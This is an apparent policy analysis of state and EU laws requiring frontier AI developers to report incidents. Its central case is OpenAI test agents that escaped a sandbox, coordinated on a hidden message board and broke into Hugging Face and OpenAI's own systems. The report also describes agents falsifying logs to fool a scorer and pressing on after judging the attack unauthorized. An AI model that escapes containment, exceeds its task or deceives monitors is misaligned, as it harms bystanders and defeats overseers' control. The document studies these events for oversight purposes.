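# Reporting security incidents at frontier AI developers to government: what must be reported and whether regulators can act on it

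## Why governments want incident reports, and who is involved

AI incident reporting laws require the companies that build the most capable models to tell a public authority about certain serious incidents. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first such law in the United States. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed, and the European Union's AI Act also requires reporting. As recently as July 2025, Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found such mandates for general-purpose AI only in China and the EU.

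The state laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train frontier models. The laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have extra duties. The European threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are subject to both the state and European rules.

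Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than any government does. They hold the training data, the test results and the logs of what each model did, and they run models that nobody outside has seen. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect that internal models will usually be more capable than public ones and will sometimes run with fewer safeguards. They think the gap may widen as companies use AI to speed up their own research.

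Voluntary publication fills only part of the gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index that graded 14 developers on what they disclose. The average score was 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for information about safeguards and 15 percent for information about effects on the world. Those grades predate the state laws, but developers still have no federal duty to report on internal models or incidents (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*). US Senator Blumenthal therefore had to ask OpenAI how often its agents had escaped containment. The September 2026 letter from his office (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee's remark to *Time* that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally. He asked for a list at least partly because the remark doesn't show how many incidents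 there were or how serious they were.

### What "security incident" can mean

The phrase covers events that have little in common except that they involve an AI company and something going wrong.

An outsider may break into a developer's systems, making the developer the victim of a fairly ordinary computer crime with an unusual target. The most valuable thing to steal is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them has the model. Attackers also target organisations that work with developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

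Misuse doesn't require a break-in, because a customer can use a working model to attack someone else. In a campaign that became public in November 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's model Claude for espionage. Covino and colleagues note that Claude carried out most of the operations, but people directed and oversaw them.

Loss of control is another type of incident, in which a model acts outside the limits its developer set, in a way the developer did not intend. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It kept them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to have no internet access. The models found an unknown software flaw, got out, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. As the San Francisco broadcaster KQED noted, OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not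 told them to break into another company. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier broken out of a sandbox too, but a simulated user had told it to, and it did not go on to attack anyone. Both incidents were evidence of what models could do, but only the Hugging Face intrusion was evidence of what they would do without being told to.

The July event also blurred the usual distinction between security and safety. As Wei and Heim describe it, security protects a system from outsiders and safety protects outsiders from the system. For Hugging Face, the event was a security incident, an ordinary intrusion. For OpenAI it was a safety incident, since its product had harmed a bystander. But the models had also moved through OpenAI's internal systems on the way out, as a disloyal employee might. The EU's Code of Practice, a rulebook that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act,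 already treats a model that copies itself out of the company as an insider threat. Representative Lieu's office (2026), in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch*, observes that the same acts by a human would be a felony.

The label matters because security and safety incidents have tended to go to different regulators through different channels, and the people who receive the reports handle them differently. Security staff keep a flaw quiet until someone has patched it, while safety investigators want others to hear about a danger so that they can avoid it. A patch also fixes less in a case of loss of control. OpenAI can close the hole in the sandbox, but that doesn't change the model's tendency to look for another one.

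### Incident, hazard and near miss

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines one in *Name it to tame it* as an event that leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that only "could plausibly lead" to one of these harms is an AI hazard.

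Wei and Heim cut the subject up differently, and for following a report through a government office their version works better, because it separates conditions from events:

- A **hazard** is a condition or capability that makes harm possible. A model that can find unknown software flaws is a hazard, even if it never uses the skill.
- A **near miss** is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Suppose the model gets out of its sandbox and an engineer cuts the connection before it reaches anyone else's systems.
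- An **incident** is any event that did harm or nearly did, so it includes near misses. The model breaks into another company's servers.

Who can discover a problem depends on whether it is a hazard or an incident. Testers can find a hazard before anything happens, but no one can detect an incident until the model has acted on something outside itself.

The Hugging Face intrusion is hard to classify even under these definitions. It did real damage to a company that had nothing to do with the test, so it was a harmful incident. But compared with the deaths and billion-dollar losses that the state laws address, it looks more like a near miss. The OECD's automated news monitor shows how easily incidents can be mislabeled. Its entry on the escapes, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), is labeled "hazard", although the summary describes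 breaches at outside companies. The software was classifying a news article that focused on future dangers, and its output is not the OECD's official view. Still, anyone counting AI incidents from that database would miss this one.

Near misses matter because they far outnumber incidents that cause harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents had done no harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, and notes that the EU and OECD definitions of an incident are based on harm that has already happened. The closest thing to a tally comes from METR, which has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges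 independent root-cause investigations*. The list includes only known cases, so it doesn't show how often such behavior occurs, and it mixes trivial cheating with serious escapes.

### What a report is for

A government may want an incident report so that it can respond to an emergency, enforce the law, or learn from what happened and help others do the same. These purposes lead to quite different rules.

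| Purpose | Trigger | Deadline | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | Harm under way or about to happen | Hours | Police, public safety agencies, whoever is under attack |
| Learning | Anything surprising, including near misses and failed safeguards | Weeks or months | Researchers, other developers, lawmakers |
| Enforcement | An event that the law defines precisely | A fixed date, so that lateness is provable | A regulator or attorney general with power to penalise |

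Learning from incidents and enforcing rules are conflicting goals, because a company that expects a fine will report as little as it can. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries try to do both. Learning often works best when whoever receives the reports has no power to punish, while enforcement requires that power and a definition of a reportable incident precise enough to hold up when a company disputes it. Wei and Heim leave emergency response out of their study because it differs so much from both.

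Reporting quickly can also hinder the response, because the engineers who would write the report are the ones trying to stop the damage. Arnold and Llerena think only a small share of incidents need a rapid response, and they would allow a slower timetable for an event like the Hugging Face intrusion. For urgent incidents, they suggest a brief notice immediately and a full account later.

In July, an emergency report from OpenAI would have come too late to help stop the attack, because Hugging Face had shut it down by itself days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. A reporting deadline doesn't help if the company doesn't yet know it has something to report. A report would have been useful almost entirely for learning how the sandbox failed, what instructions the models had, and whether anything similar had happened before. Enforcement never came up, because a California official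 told a hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

SB 53 uses a single report for several purposes. The developer must send it to an emergency office, which suits emergency response, and may be penalized for failing to send it, which suits enforcement. The usual deadline of 15 days is too late for responding to an attack in progress and probably too early for a finished analysis of its causes. A separate 24-hour deadline applies when there is imminent danger to life.

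### The California Report's argument

The arguments for SB 53 come largely from the *California Report*. Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. A group of academics and policy researchers delivered it in June 2025. An analysis for the California Assembly says SB 53 is intended to implement the group's recommendations.

Adverse event reporting, a term from medicine, means collecting reports about things that go wrong once a product is in use. Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments need it because even a perfectly designed safety policy will let some bad outcomes through. If the rule defines a reportable event by its result, such as a death or a financial loss, regulators do not have to predict every cause, and the reports will reveal unexpected ones. Companies that see a pattern can fix a shared weakness before it leads to an expensive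 failure, and standard forms make it easier for officials and industry to share information. Bommasani and colleagues also think reporting costs less than other kinds of regulation, since a company bears costs only when something happens and the agency waits for reports instead of monitoring everyone.

They acknowledge three difficulties: reportable events must be clearly defined, companies under-report even when the law requires them to report, and agencies need people who can review and investigate the reports. On the last point, they cite an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency's mandatory reporting scheme will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger. A law for frontier developers covers only a few companies, so it should produce far fewer reports, but finding staff who can understand them may be harder than handling the volume.

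They advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms, so that agencies are not overwhelmed by unimportant reports, and widening the definition as evidence comes in. They also wanted agencies to share reports with other bodies that have the relevant expertise, and users to be able to file voluntary reports alongside developers' mandatory ones. California followed the advice to start narrow. Late amendments to SB 53 confined some categories to events that actually cause harm, according to a later analysis for the California Assembly. But a narrow definition hinders the discovery of unforeseen dangers, the first benefit listed in the paper, unless someone widens it in time.

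Another gap in the argument was harder to see in June 2025. The argument is about models already in public use, and it presents reporting as a form of monitoring after release. But the Hugging Face intrusion happened during internal use, and one of the models involved had never been released. Arnold and Llerena therefore conclude that reporting rules should focus more on what developers run internally.

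### The bodies involved, and the steps between them

- **Cal OES**, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, receives reports under SB 53.
- **The California attorney general** can seek penalties from developers that break SB 53.
- **DFS**, the New York Department of Financial Services, houses the office that will receive reports under the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.
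- **IEMA-OHS**, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, receives reports under SB 315 together with the state attorney general.
- **The AI Office** is the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.
- **CISA**, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, runs federal reporting of cyber incidents.
- **METR** and **Redwood Research**, an AI safety research organisation, supplied the three people who spent six days at OpenAI studying the intrusion, the work behind Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.
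- **The UK AI Security Institute** is a British government body that studies what frontier models can do.

Getting from an event to a correction takes five steps. The developer decides whether the event meets the trigger, the legal condition that makes reporting compulsory. If it does, the developer files a report. The agency assesses the report, someone with access to the evidence investigates, and the developer corrects the fault, either voluntarily or because a government forces it to. The developer makes the first decision alone, using information that no official has, and if it wrongly decides that the event doesn't meet the trigger, the other four steps may never happen.

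## The test case: how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and who was told

The Hugging Face intrusion is unusually well documented. Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July 2026 and a detailed timeline later that month. OpenAI issued a statement on 21 July, gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and released a technical report on 26 August. Wijk and colleagues published their independent review the same day. These accounts agree on most dates, but they differ on why the models broke in.

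### The test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, a model must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, which proves that the attack worked. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the exercises are impossible, according to Wijk and colleagues, and 198 of the 898 were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop its public models from hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

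An agent is a running copy of a model that can use tools and act on its own. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which acted on their own for days. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could install software from the same internal server, and that server could reach the internet.

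### May to early July: the warnings inside OpenAI

The trouble began on 8 May, when OpenAI accidentally gave an agent in training a task that required files it could not download. The agent tried to get out through the software server and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. More agents found the notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

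On 26 May agents reached the internet through the server. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that the agents had also found access tokens Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and had used them to create a repository and a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, but its agents were using these users' accounts more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face itself.

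OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team had noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. It did not identify the team or explain why the observation went no further. By Wei and Heim's definitions, this was at least a near miss, and staff had seen it while there was still time to act.

OpenAI continued training its models and began training the persistent model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a blog post by Willison (2026) that draws on the Black Hat talk. That model could access the same server and the messages earlier agents had left on it. This kind of training rewards an agent for completing its task, so the model learns to reuse forbidden shortcuts that work. OpenAI later found that its agents had probed their surroundings more and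 more often during one of the training runs behind this model.

On 26 June agents took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server, and on 5 July responders discovered the takeover. They rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI's report does not mention telling any outsider before then. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

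OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although its own responders had identified the board on 27 June. The information did not reach the people deciding whether it was safe to continue, and a duty to report to government would have run into the same problem.

### 8 to 13 July: the escape and the intrusion

- **8 July.** Agents got back onto the internet through the rebuilt server and set up a new message board. Press reports put the escape at about 9 July, but OpenAI's log shows the first outside connection just after midnight UTC on the 8th.
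- **9 July.** Agents took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. They used it as a base for what followed.
- **10 July.** An agent found 14 working Hugging Face access tokens that someone had left in a public dataset, and posted them on the message board.
- **11 July.** Early in the morning, agents got Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal credentials. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on those servers, and hundreds of agents had dropped other work to join in.
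- **12 July.** Agents gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters, less than 13 hours after they first ran code on a single machine there.
- **13 July.** Agents downloaded private source code, and Hugging Face locked them out.

The attack was already fading by then. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them but could not identify it. Hugging Face's defenders ended the intrusion, but this unexplained shutdown helped them.

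OpenAI did not notice any of this while it was happening. It had software that reads models' written reasoning and flags misbehavior, but wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI says the version it runs now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate with hindsight, after tuning the software to recognize this kind of behavior.

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 7,677 of these to 11 July and nearly 5,000 to the two days before the agents got inside Hugging Face, so the total includes the preparation as well as the intrusion.

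The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for its databases, cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network. They read parts of some private datasets, and one agent copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Such tampering could have spread the damage well beyond one company. On 13 July agents did change a private code repository and propose merging the change, but the proposal was closed before the change took effect.

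### Why the agents did it

OpenAI (2026) said in its statement of 21 July that the models had targeted Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, and most press coverage repeated this. Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion after reading about 1,300 agent transcripts, mostly with the help of AI.

Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent most of their effort trying to fool that check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

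The transcripts also show that agents recognised the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. A few refused to take part, but more than 90 percent of the agents that had been on the board for some hours joined in.

OpenAI accepted much of this account in August. But a July report to a government office would probably have given the first explanation. An official reading it might have concluded that the fix was to keep test solutions off the internet, which would have done little about agents that already had the flags.

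### 16 to 21 July: how OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in. The company had already reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

Agents were meanwhile still moving through OpenAI's own network. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began to stop the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and then took control of a machine in a research cluster. Some of the agents active that day ran on a third model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra. These agents had regained administrator access with keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind.

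On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because its attacker had stolen them, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same event. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) had earlier reported that staff found signs of the escape in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. The two accounts are compatible, since staff could see that agents had escaped before they knew where the agents had gone. Under any rule whose deadline runs from discovery, somebody would have to decide which of these dates counts, and whether the sightings in May and June count too.

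OpenAI publicly disclosed the break-in on 21 July. It took until 25 July to stop all training and use of the research model, and on 29 July staff shut down another version from the same family.

### What the authorities knew

The clearest notice to a public authority came from the victim. Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI alerted the company, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. When it called, Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail but could not name the attacker. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation.

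There is less evidence about OpenAI's own contacts with government. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026) cites one anonymous source who said OpenAI had briefed the Trump administration before its announcement. On 23 July a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed, but Rozen's short report does not specify who briefed him or when. The National (2026) asked the FBI and the White House cyber office whether OpenAI had notified federal authorities. The FBI declined to answer, and neither the cyber office nor OpenAI had replied when the article appeared.

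OpenAI's technical report describes contacts with Hugging Face, JFrog and other affected companies, but no notice to any state or federal authority. OpenAI may well have given one. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) noted that the company was in regular contact with the federal government at the time because it was seeking approval to release its most powerful model. But a private briefing has no required contents, and outsiders can't check what OpenAI told the White House against what it later published.

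### What came out only later

The public learned about the message board in stages. On 25 July Reuters' sources described notes in which an agent explained how to escape OpenAI's controls. On 5 August OpenAI confirmed the board and the attacks on its own systems. It also disclosed that staff investigating the early July outage had found the server compromised by agents and had cleared the board, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The reports of 26 August added the number of agents and messages, as well as the missed warnings that led Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026): the sighting in late May and the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. OpenAI took two weeks from its first statement to disclose that, before the Hugging Face intrusion, staff had found that agents had broken into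 its server, and five weeks to disclose the sightings in May and June.

The August reports also showed that agents had falsified records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they examined, in which the log showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. The agents' reasoning showed that they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, but there was no sign that they were trying to deceive people.

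OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, which came from OpenAI, unless the graders and monitors use a different set of records. Which records were altered matters to any outside investigator, because the logs are the main evidence of what happened and the agents under investigation were learning to rewrite them. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that they had missed subtler changes.

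Some material is still private. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not released the exact instructions it gave the agents. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had asked for redacted agent logs.

### Other events of 2026

On 20 July, the day its staff made the connection to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI published an account of a separate escape. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused an unreleased model that escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The investigation of the July intrusion then uncovered other events.

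| What happened | Date | Who made it public | How long after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents used exposed tokens to set up a relay on Hugging Face | 26 May | OpenAI, 26 August | 3 months |
| Agents took control of OpenAI's software server | 26 June | OpenAI, 5 August | 40 days |
| Agents took over a Modal customer's program | 9 July | Modal's technology chief, 28 July | 19 days |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 5 days |
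| Agents took control of an OpenAI research cluster | 19 July | OpenAI, 5 August | 17 days |

The quickest disclosure came from a victim that had noticed an attack and had its own users to warn. Only OpenAI could have disclosed the two takeovers of its own systems, and it did so after the Hugging Face intrusion had forced an investigation. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the public might never have heard about them. Five connected events at one company can't establish how the whole industry behaves, but they show why a government that relies on victims and journalists will learn little about how developers use their models internally.

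Other companies' agents have behaved this way too. Wijk and colleagues mention that they have also built improvised message boards, and METR's list of 44 cases covers several major developers. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically themselves and investigate the worst in depth.

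## Deciding whether an event must be reported under state law

SB 53 had been in force for nearly five months when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in late May 2026. It requires a developer that discovers a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES, usually within 15 days. The developer decides whether an event meets the definition, so what the state learns about incidents depends mostly on how the law defines them.

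### The four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Compromised weights.** Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorization, alters them or copies them out, and a death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes a death or bodily injury.
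- **Deception.** A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do this outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the way it does so must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

According to Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term the same way California does. An event that falls outside California's definition therefore falls outside the other two.

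Two of the four kinds depend on a further definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The risk can come from developing, storing, using or deploying the model, so internal use counts. All the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

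- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage.

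The legislature did not define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques", but it said that the act should be "liberally construed" to achieve its purposes. This gives some support to a broad reading where the wording is unclear.

Several public summaries, including official ones, get the definition wrong. A California Senate press release from the office of Scott Wiener, the bill's author, lists "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as reportable without mentioning that someone has to be hurt. Other summaries are too narrow. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for an August 2026 hearing, describes the duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omits deception, the only kind of incident a developer must report when nobody has been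 harmed.

### The definition as a test

A developer can work through the definition in this order:

1. Was a frontier model involved? If not, the law encourages a report but does not require one.
2. Did anyone die or suffer a bodily injury because the developer lost control of the model, or because someone compromised its weights? If so, the developer must report, even if only one person was hurt.
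3. Did a single incident kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, through one of the three listed types of conduct? If so, the developer must report.
4. Did the model use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring? If not, there is no duty to report.
5. Did this happen in an evaluation designed to elicit that deception? If so, there is no duty to report.
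6. Did the manner of the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk? If so, the developer must report.

For the Hugging Face intrusion, the first three steps are fairly easy. The computing total that defines a frontier model includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't escape the law by counting only the last stage of training. OpenAI plainly lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but nobody was hurt. The models also carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three things on the catastrophic risk list, but the damage was far below $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena also conclude that the three kinds of incident requiring harm do not apply, which leaves only deception.

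### What Cal OES told the legislature

Two Assembly committees discussed the intrusion on 10 August, at a hearing they had scheduled before the news broke. Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of Cal OES, said in his opening statement that the state had learned of the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through voluntary public disclosure, not through any reporting obligation (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

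Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether any reports had come in through the SB 53 portal. He did not give a number, but said Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He didn't explain which threshold he meant or how his office had reached that view. Nobody mentioned deception, and Bauer-Kahan then listed the thresholds as she understood them: two that determine which companies the law covers, injury or death to 50 people, and $1 billion in damage.

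Earlier in the hearing Bauer-Kahan had gone further, saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She offered no evidence that any company had broken the law, and her doubt is best read as a complaint that the legislature couldn't tell. She also said it was no secret that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local took this to mean thresholds for how serious an incident must be, but she may have meant the computing and revenue thresholds. A single injury is enough for loss of control to count, although she said it counts only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. Her larger point still holds, because a very damaging cyberattack may injure nobody.

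OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, would not classify the event. He said that loss of control has technical and legal meanings, that OpenAI considers factors such as whether humans could contain the model, and that the company would follow up once it finished its investigation.

Snow's answer carries limited legal weight. SB 53 lets Cal OES make rules about which federal reporting schemes can substitute for the state's, but not about what counts as a critical safety incident. A court would have to settle that if the attorney general sued a developer for failing to report. Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and its outside investigators published the details that matter most to the legal question.

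### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the answer was uncertain. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which could count as deceiving the company. But the agents might simply have used every available means to finish the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide their actions.

The reports of 26 August showed that some agents had falsified records of their own commands, and that most of their effort went into fooling a check they expected the scoring program to make. This is far better evidence of deception than anyone had in July.

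The deception must also aim to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring", and a program that scores a test is not obviously either one. OpenAI could point out that the investigators saw no sign of agents trying to deceive people, that the falsified records were small tests, and that the check the agents feared did not exist. But the scorer belonged to OpenAI, and the agents expected it to look for exactly the kind of cheating they were doing. The law covers techniques used "to subvert" controls, which describes an aim, so an attempt could be enough even if it fails or targets a safeguard that the model only believes exists.

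The use of stolen credentials could also lead to the same result. The agents active on 19 July regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems with keys that earlier agents had left behind. Using someone else's key to pass as an authorized user is deceptive in the ordinary sense of the word, and it defeats an access control. But if that counts, almost any break-in by a model at its own developer would count too. A court would have to decide whether the legislature meant the phrase to be that broad.

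The message board is weaker evidence of deception. Unauthorized communication is deception only if the agents tried to conceal it. Mission Local describes their messages as secret, but the agents posted them on a server where OpenAI's responders found them in June.

Together, the August findings make it more likely than not that this element is met, mostly because of the falsified records. The remaining uncertainty is more about what the law means than about what the agents did.

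### Does the exception for evaluations apply?

Some press accounts treated the incident as exempt from reporting because OpenAI was running a test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation involved. Mission Local also described the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

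The exception is narrower than both descriptions. It applies only to deception, so an injury during a test would still be reportable. It also covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer to get around its controls. Developers run such tests, for example by giving a model a motive to disable its monitoring and seeing whether it lies about having done so. Without the exception, a developer might have to report a successful safety test to the state as an incident, which would discourage testing.

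OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test whether its models could exploit particular software flaws inside the sandbox, not whether they would falsify records or break out of it. The models were supposed to attack systems that were part of the exercises, but the controls they got past were OpenAI's own. Arnold and Llerena likewise think this element is arguably met, since as far as they knew the test was not designed to produce an attack on a real company.

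The words "designed to elicit this behavior" would add little if the exception covered every hacking test. That would follow from an argument OpenAI might make, that hacking tests naturally invite a model to get around controls. The exception is also irrelevant to some of the earlier events, such as the first attempt to get out through the software server, on 8 May, which came from an agent in training.

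### Did the event show a materially increased catastrophic risk?

Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. They accept that a model able to hack on its own can do more damage, but say the same is true of almost any more capable model. The intrusion caused limited financial harm and no injuries, which they consider far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the definition.

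There is a reasonable case that the event had to be reported. The law requires evidence of increased risk, so the small amount of actual damage doesn't settle the matter. The agents gained enough access at Hugging Face that they might have spread the damage widely by tampering with its public files. The August reports added evidence about the models' tendencies as well as their abilities, since some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. OpenAI's failure to notice also matters, because the definition covers risk from how a developer develops and uses a model, and the same model poses more risk when its developer can't see what its agents are doing.

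But the model must use deceptive techniques "in a manner that" shows increased risk, which seems to require a link between the deception and the danger. It isn't enough for the event as a whole to show increased risk. In July that link was weak. The clearest deception was the falsified records, but every case Wijk and colleagues found was trivial. The most dangerous conduct was the attack on Hugging Face, but the deception in it was mainly directed at Hugging Face's systems.

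OpenAI could answer that agents faking minor log entries do not bring anyone closer to a billion-dollar loss. The state could reply that the attack and the falsified records served the same purpose, since the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool OpenAI's scoring program. A court reading the act liberally might accept the state's argument. The law also does not specify a baseline, so it is unclear whether the risk must have increased since the previous model, the developer's last assessment, or the day before.

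The August facts therefore weaken Cal OES's conclusion but do not overturn it. The evaluation exception probably does not apply, and the deception element is probably met, so whether OpenAI had to report the event depends on a disputed reading of the last element. OpenAI had a defensible argument for not reporting. Cal OES may have had a good argument for agreeing, but Snow did not give one.

Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer or official often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has grown, without the information a report is supposed to produce. This case supports their objection, because it took outside researchers to document the falsified records. They published 37 days after OpenAI learned that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than twice the law's reporting deadline.

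### Harder cases

The same test gives some surprising results for other events.

| Event | Must the developer report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign government copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Compromised weights count only after a death or injury |
| A model acting outside its limits injures one person | Yes | Loss of control needs only one injury |
| A model injures one person while doing what a customer told it to do | Probably not | The developer has not clearly lost control, and the harm is not catastrophic |
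| A model escapes its sandbox, and an engineer stops it before it reaches anyone | Usually not | Without harm, only deception can make it reportable |
| A model acting alone does $900 million in damage, and nobody is hurt | Probably not | The damage is below $1 billion |
| A model acting alone does $600 million in damage in each of two separate attacks | Probably not | The threshold applies to a single incident |
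| Hackers direct a model through an attack that does $2 billion in damage | Probably not | Humans oversaw the attack |
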